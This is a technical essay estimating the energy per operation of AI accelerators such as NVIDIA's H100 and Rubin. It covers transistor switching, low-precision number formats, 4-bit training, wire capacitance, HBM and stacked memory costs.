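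Ho and colleagues count 6 transistors for each of the multiplier's 16 AND gates, 28 for each of its 8 full adders and 12 for each of its 4 half adders, for a total of 368. They round this down to 300 because designers can often merge gates. Only a fraction of the transistors, called the activity factor, switches in any one clock cycle. At a typical 10%, about 30 transistors switch per operation. At 31 attojoules per switch, each operation uses 0.9 femtojoules (0.9 × 10^-15 joules), which gives about 10^15 operations per joule, excluding the energy used by wires.

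The 10% figure is typical of whole chips, where many circuits are idle at any moment. A multiplier that receives new random bits every cycle is busier. The output of an AND gate is then 1 a quarter of the time, so it rises from 0 to 1 in 3/16 of cycles, or 19%. The sum output of an adder rises in 25% of cycles. A busy multiplier would therefore make 60 to 75 switches, although the many zeros in neural networks lower this number. A chip's power can depend heavily on its data. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025), an H800, a close relative of the H100, drew less than 200 watts when all its inputs were zero. With random inputs, it quickly reached its 350-watt limit.

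### Overhead in real chips

Neural networks usually sum thousands of products, and the total needs more bits than any single product. A sum of 4,096 eight-bit products can fill 20 bits, and a 20-bit adder made of full adders has 560 transistors, more than the multiplier. Matrix units reduce this overhead by summing a group of products first, then adding that sum to a running total in 32-bit floating point.

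A processor also has to fetch each instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers it applies to. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules, scaled to an old 45-nanometre process. A single 16-bit multiply-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the arithmetic. NVIDIA reduced the overhead's share of the energy by making each instruction do more. The matrix instruction it introduced in 2017 does 64 multiplications and 64 additions for 110 picojoules, which cuts the overhead to about a fifth of the total. In a 2026 lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally put it at about 11% for current GPUs. That leaves little to save in GPUs, but the overhead is still much larger in ordinary processors. An ARM A15 core uses about 250 picojoules on an instruction, nearly 8,000 times what a 16-bit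 addition requires.

Storing numbers near the arithmetic units also takes energy. In a specialised accelerator built by NVIDIA's researchers, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, while small on-chip memories and data movement used the other 53%.

Ho and colleagues allow for all this with a range of 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. The upper end assumes ten times as many transistors as the bare multiplier, with nearly all of them switching. They check the tenfold overhead against the H100, which has 80 billion transistors and performs 989 × 10^12 FP16 operations a second at 1.83 billion cycles a second. That is 148,000 transistors for each operation it completes per cycle. If a third of those serve FP16 arithmetic, each operation uses about 49,000, ten times the 4,800 they estimate for a 16-bit multiplier.

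The same check on the Rubin gives a similar result. The chip has 336 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA. If it runs at the H100's clock speed, that is about 17,600 transistors per FP4 operation, or 1,760 switches at 10% activity. An estimate from its power is close to that. At 1,800 watts, each FP4 operation uses 51 femtojoules, enough for about 1,700 switches of 31 attojoules each. The agreement is partly luck, because wires use a large share of that energy, so the true number of switches must be lower. Even if wires use half of it, the Rubin needs nearly 30 times as many switches per operation as the minimal multiplier.

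### How energy grows with the number of bits

A multiplier for N-bit numbers laid out like the one above needs N² AND gates, N(N − 2) full adders and N half adders, which together take 34N² − 44N transistors. That is 368 transistors for 4 bits, 1,824 for 8 and 8,000 for 16, so each of these doublings in bits multiplies the transistor count by between four and five. Energy grows at a similar rate. In figures by the engineer Mark Horowitz that Dally reproduces, an 8-bit integer multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules and a 32-bit one takes 3.1, which is 15.5 times as much energy for four times the bits.

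This quadratic rule applies only to multiplication. In the same figures, a 32-bit integer addition uses just over three times as much energy as an 8-bit one. Moving a number along a wire takes the same energy for every bit, so the total is proportional to the number of bits. A 16-bit floating-point multiplication and addition together take 1.5 picojoules and the 32-bit versions take 4.6, so halving the number of bits reduced the energy by a factor of 3.1, rather than the factor of 4 expected from the quadratic rule.

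Floating-point numbers depart further from the rule because the circuit multiplies only their significant digits and adds their exponents. FP16 has 11 significant binary digits, the usual FP8 format has four, and FP4 has two, counting a leading 1 that isn't stored. The products have different exponents, so the circuit must align them before adding them. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) gives formulas for the number of logic cells in each part. The table applies them to one multiplication and its share of the addition.

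| Format | Digits multiplied | Multiplier cells | Adder cells | Shifter cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 24 | 110 |
| FP8 | 4 | 16 | 24 | 110 |
| FP4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 33 |

These cells differ in size, so the counts are only a rough guide to energy, but the multiplier goes from being the largest part in FP16 to by far the smallest in FP4. *LLM-FP4* (2023) reports a similar result for circuits designed for a 40-nanometre process, where multipliers take up most of the area in integer units and adders take up most of it in floating-point units.

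*INT v.s. FP* finds that NVFP4 uses 0.55 times the energy of FP8 when the 32-bit running total and the scale factors are included, while the quadratic rule predicts 0.25. The running total is probably the main reason. It stays at 32 bits in every format, and its energy is divided among 16 products in the NVFP4 design, compared with 32 in the FP8 design. The scale factors seem to matter less. *M2XFP* (2026) compared NVFP4 with MXFP4, a 4-bit format with a simpler scale factor for every 32 numbers, and found that NVFP4's arithmetic unit was only 2.3% larger. Both estimates leave out most of the chip, and *INT v.s. FP* also leaves out wires and registers.

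### Testing the rule on Rubin

Published speeds are another test, if a chip draws about the same power in every format. The table gives speeds relative to FP16. The Blackwell column, for NVIDIA's previous generation, uses measurements from *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025), and the Rubin column uses NVIDIA's dense ratings.

| Format | If energy grows with bits squared | If energy grows with bits | Blackwell | Rubin |
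|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FP8 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| FP4 | 16 | 4 | 4.0 | 8.8 |

Blackwell follows the linear rule almost exactly. Rubin seems to follow the quadratic rule from FP16 to FP8 and the linear one from FP8 to FP4, but the first jump more likely reflects a design choice than physics. Rubin's matrix units take in the same number of bits per second in FP8 and FP4, but less than half as many in FP16. NVIDIA seems to have given FP16 fewer circuits because AI customers need it less.

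Rubin runs TF32 at half the rate of FP16, which also suggests that data paths matter more than multipliers. Both formats multiply numbers with 11 significant bits, but each TF32 number takes up 32 bits in memory instead of 16.

Ho and colleagues convert their FP4 ceiling to FP16 by dividing it by 16. Dividing by Rubin's ratio of 8.8 instead would make the FP16 ceiling almost twice as high.

### How much smaller formats have contributed

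The industry has relied heavily on shorter numbers, as NVIDIA's history shows. In 2023 Dally attributed a 1,000-fold rise in the speed of a single GPU over ten years to four factors: 16 from number formats, 12.5 from more complex instructions, 2.5 from better manufacturing processes and 2 from sparsity. In his 2026 lecture he gave a total of 5,000 over 12 years, including factors of 32 from formats, only 3 from manufacturing and 2 from putting two chips in one package.

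These figures are speeds, so they overstate the gain in efficiency. The second chip doubles power as well as speed, and few users benefited from the factor of 2 for sparsity. Without those two factors, the gain is about 1,200-fold, and number formats account for half of it on a logarithmic scale.

Dally said that each halving of the bits saved a factor of 4, or almost 4 for the last step. The three halvings from FP32 to FP4 would then save a factor of nearly 64, but his total is 32. That total is right if the step from FP8 to FP4 gave only a factor of 2, as it does in the published speeds of Blackwell and Rubin.

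A wider survey shows smaller gains. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compared the speed of AI chips in different number formats with their speed in FP32. On average, matrix units were about 8 times faster in FP16, 13 times faster in 8-bit integers and 18 times faster in 4-bit integers. Going from 8 to 4 bits therefore increased average speed by a factor of only 1.4. The gain from FP32 to FP16 is larger than the quadratic rule predicts because it also includes the benefit of using matrix units.

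### Training models in 4 bits

Short formats save energy only if the model still works. Rounding adds a small error to every number, and in training these errors can build up over trillions of tokens. Researchers usually measure the effect by the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Using 8 bits raises the loss very little. In *INT v.s. FP*, a model with 3 billion weights trained on 200 billion tokens in FP8 had a final loss 0.11% higher than an otherwise identical model trained in BF16, a common 16-bit format.

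Training in 4 bits became practical in 2025. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-weight model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed close to that of an FP8 version, though a small gap appeared late in training, and it scored about as well on test tasks.

Two studies from 2026 compared 4-bit training with BF16. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best published techniques and trained two models on a trillion tokens each, one with 8 billion weights and one with about 30 billion that uses 3 billion for each token. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared ten 4-bit methods on an 8-billion-weight model over a shorter run.

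| Study | Model | Tokens | Method | Loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4, last 15% of layers in BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4, last 15% of layers in BF16 | under 0.81% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion* | 8 billion | 160 billion | NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 0.87% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion* | 8 billion | 160 billion | NVFP4, no blocks in BF16 | 1.3% |
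| *Format-Aware Fusion* | 8 billion | 160 billion | MXFP4, two methods | 2.1% and 6.5% |

The last layers of the network appear to need higher precision. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-weight model in NVFP4, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. Short tests can miss such failures. The ranking of the methods the team compared did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and some of the weaker methods looked best at first. The team has not yet shown that its conclusions hold for larger production runs.

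Keeping 15% of layers in BF16 on a Rubin greatly reduces its speed. If those layers do 15% of the arithmetic at 4 × 10^15 operations a second and the rest runs at 35 × 10^15, the average speed is 16 × 10^15. That is slightly slower than training entirely in FP8, which runs at 17.5 × 10^15 and is more accurate. On Blackwell, where BF16 is relatively faster, the same mixture would still be almost 40% faster than FP8. Running the sensitive layers in FP8 would raise Rubin's average to about 30 × 10^15, but Agrusa and colleagues tested only BF16 for those layers. NVIDIA's 2025 paper suggests 8 bits as a possible alternative to BF16 for the final phase of training.

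### Running models in 4 bits and below

Running a finished model in 4 bits is easier than training one, because rounding errors do not feed back into the weights. CoreWeave's Vera Rubin test used NVFP4 for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Besides its scale factors, the format relies on cutting off extreme values so that its 16 codes cover the range where most numbers lie. Dally says cutting off the right amount makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

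Some 4-bit designs still need 8 bits for part of the model. In *M2XFP*'s comparison, one rival design needed 8 bits for more than half of its groups of numbers to match the others' accuracy, which removed much of its energy advantage.

Switching from floating point to integers of the same length could save more energy. According to *INT v.s. FP*, a 4-bit integer version of NVFP4 uses 38% less energy than NVFP4 itself, because its sums need no shifting. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) estimated that 8-bit floating point needs 53% more circuitry than 8-bit integers. Integers are evenly spaced, so one very large value in a group leaves few codes for the rest. Multiplying the data by a rotation matrix, and the weights by its inverse, spreads large values across the group without changing the product. The integer format was less accurate than NVFP4 on all 12 models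 tested, which had between 0.6 and 235 billion weights, but became more accurate on all 12 when this rotation was added.

Rubin already supports weights of about 3 bits, but they save memory instead of arithmetic. Ibarra and colleagues explain that each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight values shared by 512 weights. The table adds an eighth of a bit per weight, for a total of 3.125 bits. For a model with 2.8 trillion weights, this cuts storage from about 1,490 gigabytes in MXFP4 to 1,090. But the chip looks up an 8-bit value for each index and multiplies in FP8, which runs at half the speed of FP4. The method's accuracy will depend on how well software chooses the eight values.

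### Why shorter numbers have little more to give

Moving from FP32 to FP4 made numbers eight times shorter and brought a 32-fold gain. Numbers can shrink only another factor of 4 before they reach a single bit. Further savings are also likely to be proportional to length at best, because FP4's multiplier is already so small that removing it entirely would save little.

Scale factors reduce the remaining gain further. An NVFP4 number takes 4.5 bits, because its share of an 8-bit scale factor adds half a bit. With the same scale factors, a 2-bit format would take 2.5 bits per number and a 1-bit format 1.5, which is 1.8 and 3 times fewer than NVFP4. Models would also lose accuracy, and 4-bit training already has trouble with some layers. A further gain of about 2 times from using integers or slightly shorter numbers seems plausible.

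Dally is more optimistic. He admits that the easy steps are over, but expects formats well below 4 bits and "a bunch of doublings" still to come. He points out that compression can store symbols in less than one bit each. This would cut the energy of moving data, but the chip would have to decode the symbols before multiplying them, so the arithmetic would benefit much less.

Logarithmic numbers, another of his proposals, turn multiplication into addition. They are also slightly more accurate, with a maximum error of 9% in a 4-bit format, versus 13% for comparable floating-point numbers. But they make addition harder, and at 4 bits addition already uses most of the energy. NVIDIA has a patent application for a circuit that postpones the difficult conversion out of logarithmic form until after thousands of additions, which would remove most of that penalty.

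### Sparsity

Many of the weights in a trained network are close to zero, and pruning can remove most of them with little loss of accuracy. But the remaining weights lie in irregular positions, and finding and matching them can use more energy than skipping the multiplications saves. One of Dally's experimental chips multiplied only the non-zero numbers but then had to sort the products into the right places, which he called almost exactly the wrong approach. NVIDIA's 2:4 scheme avoids this overhead because its pattern is regular.

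Sparsity improves measured energy efficiency by less than the twofold increase in rated speed. In the tests of Hopper and other chips, sparse FP16 multiplication did 1.75 times as many nominal operations per joule as dense multiplication on an A100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip of 2020. The ratio was 1.76 on an RTX 4090 graphics card and 1.5 on an H800.

Rubin's newer version also leaves part of the work dense. In attention, the step in which a model weighs earlier tokens against each other, Rubin computes all the scores before discarding half of them, so only the second of the two large matrix multiplications needs less arithmetic. If the two are equal in size, this saves a quarter of their combined arithmetic. Ibarra and colleagues note that Rubin can apply the scheme to other layers too. Keeping fewer than two numbers in four would save more but discard more information.

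### Specialised circuits

A chip that does only one kind of calculation can drop most of its control circuits. Instruction overhead is already down to 11%, so removing all of it would make a GPU at most about 1.12 times as efficient. Simpler memories and shorter data paths could improve efficiency further.

An NVIDIA test chip that does 4-bit integer arithmetic for language models achieved 95.6 × 10^12 operations per joule, about five times the Rubin's FP4 figure. But half of its input values were zero, and it ran at 0.46 volts, which limited its clock speed to 152 megahertz, compared with 1,760 megahertz at 1.05 volts. By the CV² formula, it would achieve about 41 × 10^12 operations per joule at 0.7 volts, roughly twice the Rubin's figure. The comparison still favors the test chip because the Rubin's power also covers large external memories and fast links to other chips, but the test chip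 had the disadvantage of an older manufacturing process.

Specialised chips also risk becoming obsolete when models change. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, used an unusual form of attention that a chip with standard attention built into its circuits could not have run well. Dally therefore favours general matrix instructions, which almost every neural network can use. Chips with a single model's weights fixed in hardware avoid even more overhead, but they cannot switch to a better model.

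## Wires and memory: the cost of moving data

The minimal 4-bit multiplier uses 0.9 femtojoules per operation once both numbers are at its inputs. Moving them there usually takes far more energy than multiplying them. Sending a 4-bit number one millimetre across a chip at 0.7 volts uses about twice the energy of a complete FP4 operation on a Rubin, and reading it from the memory beside the processor uses about 500 times the energy of that operation.

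### Why thin wires use as much energy as thick ones

A wire and the conductors around it form a capacitor. If the wire has a square cross-section of width w and is separated from its neighbours on all four sides by gaps of the same width, each face has a capacitance per unit length of κε₀ × w/w. Here ε₀ is a physical constant, 0.0885 picofarads per centimetre, and κ is the dielectric constant of the insulator in the gap. The two widths cancel, so shrinking the wire and its gaps together doesn't change the capacitance per unit length. Silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, has a κ of about 4, which gives 1.4 picofarads per centimetre for the four faces. The electric field at the corners adds to this, and real wires are taller than they are wide, which brings the total to about 2. Ho and colleagues found that this figure stayed near 2 in the industry's roadmaps from 2007 to 2022, and that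 the 2022 edition projects no reduction over the following 15 years.

One millimetre of wire therefore has a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads, and raising it to 0.7 volts draws CV² = 0.2 × 10^-12 × 0.49, or about 0.1 picojoules. Only a rise in voltage draws this energy, and in random data the voltage rises for one bit in four, so the average is about 0.025 picojoules per bit per millimetre. A chip the size of the H100 is about 28 millimetres across, so moving a bit across it takes about 0.7 picojoules, close to the 0.6 that Ho and colleagues list.

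### Why wires take a growing share

A transistor gate of 64 attofarads has the same capacitance as 0.32 micrometres of wire. Ho and colleagues infer from the H100's power that each transistor comes with about 0.24 micrometres of wire, which would make wires 43% of the total capacitance. They assume that a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, that the chip runs at 1 volt and that charging wires uses all of its power. Assuming 0.7 volts and half the power gives almost the same length. Similarly, a 2004 study they cite by Magen and colleagues found that wires used about half of the switching power, and Mamaluy and colleagues put the wires' share at up to half.

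If every transistor shrinks to half its length and width, its gate capacitance halves. The wires between neighbouring transistors also become half as long, so their share of the energy stays the same. But designers usually fill the space they gain with more transistors, so a wire across the whole chip stays the same length and uses as much energy as before, while each operation uses half as much. After three such halvings, a cross-chip wire that once used as much energy as an operation would use eight times as much as the operation.

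*IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine* (2015) estimated, more pessimistically, that the capacitance of the wiring in one grid square of a chip's layout had stayed constant since the 90-nanometre generation, even though the squares had shrunk. On that assumption, moving data already used most of the energy in complex chips made with the finest processes of the time.

### How much better wires could become

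Making wires thinner without moving them closer together reduces their capacitance a little, but it increases their resistance more. Signals then take longer to arrive, so designers have to add amplifiers along the way, which use energy. Spacing the wires further apart also reduces capacitance, but it makes the chip larger and its wires longer.

A better insulator can cut a wire's capacitance by a factor of 4 at most, because κ is about 4 for silicon dioxide and 1 for a vacuum. Advanced chips already use insulators with a κ of about 2.5 to 3, which leaves a further factor of 2.5 to 3 at most, and the materials with the lowest values are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Ho and colleagues allow for a tenfold reduction in capacitance per unit length in their most optimistic case. This seems unachievable in a dense chip, because even if a vacuum replaced silicon dioxide, wider spacing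 would have to provide another factor of 2.5.

Shorter wires would use proportionally less energy. Ho and colleagues assume that the average wire is about five times as long as the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next. In the industry's roadmap, this pitch falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, which would shorten the average wire by about a fifth. Designers could save much more energy on data that now travel millimetres or centimetres, if they can put memory closer to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

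### Energy per bit from register to rack

Processors keep data in a hierarchy of memories. Registers, the smallest and closest, hold the numbers an arithmetic unit is about to use. Larger on-chip memories use SRAM, which stores each bit in a circuit of six or more transistors. These memories are called caches when the hardware decides what they hold. The main memory uses DRAM, which stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor and is much denser than SRAM. In AI chips the DRAM is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips next to the processor in the same package.

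Mark Horowitz's 2014 table, for chips of the 45-nanometre generation, made the cost of this hierarchy widely known.

| Reading 64 bits in 2014 | Picojoules | Picojoules per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 8-kilobyte cache | 10 | 0.16 |
| 32-kilobyte cache | 20 | 0.31 |
| 1-megabyte cache | 100 | 1.6 |
| DRAM | 1,300–2,600 | 20–41 |

The cache energies grow roughly with the square root of capacity, as expected if wires use most of the energy. A memory with four times the capacity covers four times the area, so its wires are twice as long. Going from 8 to 32 kilobytes doubles the energy, exactly as this rule predicts. Going from 32 kilobytes to 1 megabyte multiplies it by 5, compared with a predicted 5.7.

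The most detailed recent figures are for NVIDIA's A100. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a model of the energy that language models use, takes them from published measurements. Reading a bit from a core's own memory takes 1.6 picojoules, compared with 4.7 from the cache that all cores share and 13.1 from HBM. The first two figures are much higher than the energy of the wires alone, because the chip also has to select the right cells, amplify their signals and pass them through buffers and switches.

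Of the A100's 13.1 picojoules per bit for HBM, 4.6 go to the memory stack and its link to the processor, and the other 8.5 are overhead inside the processor. Published HBM figures differ partly because some leave out this overhead. *FlashAccel* (2026) gives 3.0 picojoules per bit for HBM3E, the generation before the Rubin's HBM4, but that figure covers only the memory. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 11.7 for the H100, based on the same kind of measurement as the A100's 13.1.

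Measured memory energy is higher than the lowest of these figures. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) recorded 248 watts for the HBM3E of NVIDIA's H200 while it delivered 4.52 terabytes a second, or 6.9 picojoules per bit. They also tested 36 older HBM2 chips and found that power depends on the data. Flipping every signal on one set of internal wires used 29% more power than keeping those signals constant.

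It is not clear how much HBM4 improves on this. Olgun and colleagues extended their model to HBM4 and obtained 6.2 to 6.7 picojoules per bit, about the same as HBM3E when each runs at its top speed. SK hynix, which makes HBM, claims a gain in power efficiency of more than 40%, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Part of the difference is that the model starts from the currents of HBM2 chips, so it misses manufacturing improvements. The best-known change, a lower interface voltage, accounts for little of the claimed gain. Samsung reduced the voltage of its memory interface from 1.1 to 0.75 volts, according to Ahmad, Wong and Nishball's report from a chip design conference, *ISSCC 2026* (2026). This cuts the interface's energy by about half, but the interface uses only about 14% of HBM's energy, so the overall saving is about 7%.

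The Rubin's power rating limits how much energy it can use for each bit it reads. At 20 × 10^12 bytes a second and 1,800 to 2,300 watts, the limit is 11 to 14 picojoules, including everything else the chip is doing. The same calculation, using the power and bandwidth figures in *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (2026), gives 25 picojoules for the A100, 18 for the H200 and 22 for NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra. The modelled 6.7 picojoules for HBM4 and the A100's internal overhead of 8.5 add up to 15.2, which exceeds the Rubin's limit, so at least one of the two figures must be too high for the Rubin.

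The energy needed to move a bit between chips varies even more, mostly with distance. Two chips in the same package can exchange data using 0.25 to 0.36 picojoules per bit, according to test results from Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC that Ahmad and colleagues describe. Links between separate GPUs in a server use about 8 picojoules per bit. Between racks, data usually travel as light, sent and received by plug-in transceivers. In 2025 NVIDIA said that a transceiver carrying 1.6 × 10^12 bits per second uses 30 watts, or about 19 picojoules per bit at each end of the link.

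| Path of the data | Picojoules per bit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Register to arithmetic unit | 0.0025–0.01 | 0.1 mm of wire at 0.7 volts |
| Chip to chip in one package | 0.25–0.36 | Test chips, Ahmad and colleagues |
| Across a large chip | 0.6–0.7 | Wire only |
| Memory inside a core | 1.6 | A100, Karfakis and colleagues |
| Shared cache | 4.7 | A100, Karfakis and colleagues |
| HBM4, without processor overhead | 6.2–6.7 | Model, Olgun and colleagues |
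| GPU to GPU | 8 | Karfakis and colleagues |
| HBM, with processor overhead | 11.7 | H100, Vartziotis and colleagues |
| Rack to rack, each end | 19 | NVIDIA's transceiver power |

Reading from DRAM takes less energy now than in Horowitz's table, but so does arithmetic. In 2014, reading a 16-bit number from DRAM took 220 to 430 times as much energy as a multiplication and addition. On an H100, it takes about 180 times as much. On a Rubin, the ratio rises again, to about 300 for a 4-bit weight.

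### How reuse decides what dominates

A memory read that uses a lot of energy adds little per operation if the chip uses the data many times. Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte read from memory, measures this reuse. When a language model with 70 billion weights in FP16 runs on H100s, each generated token needs two operations per weight, or 1.4 × 10^11 in total. (Vartziotis and colleagues count six per weight, which is the figure for training.) At their figure of 0.52 picojoules per operation, the arithmetic takes 0.073 joules. The weights occupy 1.12 × 10^12 bits, so reading them once at 11.7 picojoules per bit takes 13.1 joules.

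A chip that generates text for one user at a time (a batch size of 1) has to read all the model's weights for every token. With a larger batch, it reads each weight once and applies it to one token for every user in the batch.

| Batch size | Arithmetic per token (J) | Reading weights per token (J) | Share used by reading weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.073 | 13.1 | 99% |
| 16 | 0.073 | 0.82 | 92% |
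| 180 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 0.073 | 0.013 | 15% |

Energy per token falls about 150-fold from the first row of the table to the last, with the same chip and arithmetic. Measurements show a similar range. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) found that an H100 uses about 1 picojoule per operation when arithmetic limits its speed, and 10 to 1,000 times as much with small batches. The table implies 94 picojoules per operation at a batch size of 1.

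At small batch sizes, the arithmetic also uses more energy than the table suggests, because matrix units work on blocks of a fixed size. The H100's matrix instruction always processes 64 rows, according to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), and the chip fills unused rows with zeros. On an A100, Karfakis and colleagues found that this padding multiplied the number of operations by up to 64. It did not slow the chip, because the matrix units were already waiting for memory, but the padding and the extra on-chip traffic together accounted for up to a fifth of the energy used above idle.

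The number of operations per byte the H100 needs to run at full speed happens to be close to the number at which arithmetic starts to use more energy than memory. The H100 version in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* can do 835 × 10^12 16-bit operations a second and read 3.9 × 10^12 bytes a second from memory, so it needs 214 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Arithmetic uses more energy than memory above about 180 operations per byte.

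Micron, another maker of HBM, said in a Hot Chips talk reported by ServeTheHome that the speed of AI chips triples every two years while HBM bandwidth less than doubles. Chips should therefore need to reuse data more with each generation. Shorter number formats explain much of this trend. The Rubin needs 1,750 operations per byte in FP4 but only about 200 in FP16, slightly fewer than the H100.

Larger batches do not save energy on reading the KV cache, a store of intermediate results from earlier tokens, because users cannot share a cache unless their texts overlap. In Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, the cache takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token. For a conversation of 8,000 tokens, reading it uses about 0.25 joules per generated token at any batch size, more than three times the energy of the arithmetic on the weights. In long conversations, reading memory therefore still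 uses most of the energy unless the model compresses its KV cache or reads only part of it.

Training and prompt processing reuse data much more. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers takes 1.4 × 10^11 operations on 100 megabytes of inputs and results, or almost 1,400 operations per byte. If each number crosses the link to HBM only once, an A100 uses 0.08 picojoules per operation on HBM and 0.70 on arithmetic. But the memories near its arithmetic units cannot hold whole matrices, so the chip splits the work into tiles and reads the same numbers from its cache repeatedly. With tiles of 128 × 256 results, divided into blocks of 64 × 64 within a core, the shared cache adds about 0.44 picojoules per operation and the core memory about 0.40. The total of 1.6 is somewhat too high, because the A100's power rating allows only 1.3 at full speed, but it suggests that moving data takes about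 half the energy even when HBM uses very little.

### What power measurements show

The H100 uses 1 picojoule per operation at full speed, which supports that estimate. If the matrix units use 0.52 picojoules of that, the other half goes to moving data on the chip and to power the chip draws even when idle.

HBM takes a large share of the chip's power when the chip reads from memory as fast as it can. Olgun and colleagues measured 248 watts for HBM, which is 35% of the H200's 700-watt rating. That figure excludes the energy of moving the data within the processor. Adiletta and colleagues put HBM's share at 30 to 50% of the total energy for small batches.

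Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *The xPU-athalon*. They ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on several kinds of AI chip in or before April 2026. They measured total power in three states but did not break it down by component.

| Chip | Idle | Generating text | Processing the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 and H100 | 20% | 50–60% | 75–100% |
| AMD MI300 | 20% | 80% | 75–100% |
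| SambaNova SN-30 | 40% | 75% | 75–100% |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Generating text raises the NVIDIA chips' power draw above idle by 30 to 40% of their rated power, or 210 to 280 watts for an H100. At 11.7 picojoules per bit, reading the H100's HBM at full speed should take about 310 watts, so these measurements are what one would expect from a chip that spends most of its time reading memory.

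A second test allows a closer check of the energy per bit. Adiletta and colleagues ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model on four H100s, which used 34% of their rated power and 32% of their memory bandwidth while generating text. If idle power is 20% of the rating, each chip used 98 watts above idle. Reading HBM at 32% of full speed should take 100 watts. The calculation leaves out the energy used for arithmetic, so the inputs don't justify such a close match, but the result suggests that the energy per bit is about right.

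In that test, idle power was larger than the power used to read memory. Part of the problem is that chips wait between steps. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) found that an H200 running standard software was computing for less than half the time it took to generate 1,000 tokens, because it had to wait for the host processor to start each step. Lowering the chip's clock speed in this setup saved energy without slowing the output. Better software could remove many of these gaps without changing the chip.

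### Stacking memory on the processor

Data in HBM travel a long way even though the memory is close to the processor. A bit moves sideways across its DRAM chip to a column of vertical connections in the middle, down through the stack, across a slab of silicon called an interposer, and from the edge of the processor to the core that needs it. Adiletta and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes 74% of HBM's energy to movement inside the stack, 14% to the interface and 12% to opening the row of cells that holds the data. In slides that Stanford (2026) published from a memory panel, AMD's Ralph Wittig put data movement at up to 90%.

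Stacking DRAM directly on the processor removes most of the sideways distance data has to travel. In hybrid bonding, manufacturers join the copper contacts of two chips directly, with only a few micrometres between neighbouring connections. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) gives 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit for such memory, about 80% less than HBM. The start-up d-Matrix reported 0.35 from a test chip at the same Stanford panel. Wittig's slide gives about 0.2, compared with 3.5 for HBM and 12 for memory on the circuit board. The 0.2 figure probably covers only the connection, since opening the row of cells alone takes 0.18 in Adiletta and colleagues' model.

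The total saving also depends on how much energy is used inside the processor. If that stayed the same on the A100, replacing HBM's 4.6 picojoules per bit with 0.8 would reduce the total from 13.1 to 9.3, or by only 29%. Saving more requires each core to read mainly from the memory directly above it. A model's weights suit this arrangement because each core can keep its own part of a weight matrix, and only the much smaller inputs have to travel between cores. If the total fell to 1 picojoule per bit, reading the weights of the 70-billion-weight model at a batch size of 1 would take 1.1 joules per token instead of 13.1, and arithmetic would begin to use more energy than memory at a batch size of about 15 instead of 180.

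Manufacturers expect less from their first products. Samsung estimates that putting four memory stacks directly on a processor would save about 100 watts in a system with a 1,200-watt GPU, according to ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). That is about 8% of the GPU's power, though Samsung's design also provides more bandwidth. Stacking DRAM on top of a processor makes the processor harder to cool.

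Designers can also shorten the wires by making each memory stack smaller. Adiletta and colleagues propose an HBM-like stack that holds only 768 megabytes and, in their model, uses 1.45 picojoules per bit instead of 3.44. It would cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte. An AI model with 70 billion weights in NVFP4 would need more than 50 of these stacks, spread over many chips, and the links between the chips would use some of the energy saved.

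### Larger memories, on and off the chip

Reading data from the shared cache instead of HBM saves about 8 picojoules per bit on an A100. But the H100's cache holds at most 60 megabytes, while a model with 70 billion weights needs about 39 gigabytes for them in NVFP4 and 140 in FP16.

SRAM has also almost stopped shrinking. Ahmad and colleagues report figures from the chip company MediaTek showing that, between TSMC's 5- and 2-nanometre processes, the area of logic circuits fell by 40%, but that of one common type of memory cell fell by only 2%. At about 39 megabits per square millimetre, a chip the size of the H100 made entirely of memory cells would hold only 4 gigabytes. *LLMET* (2026) adds that a flat SRAM of several gigabytes would need a prohibitive amount of wiring, and instead studies caches made of stacked layers of a denser memory cell.

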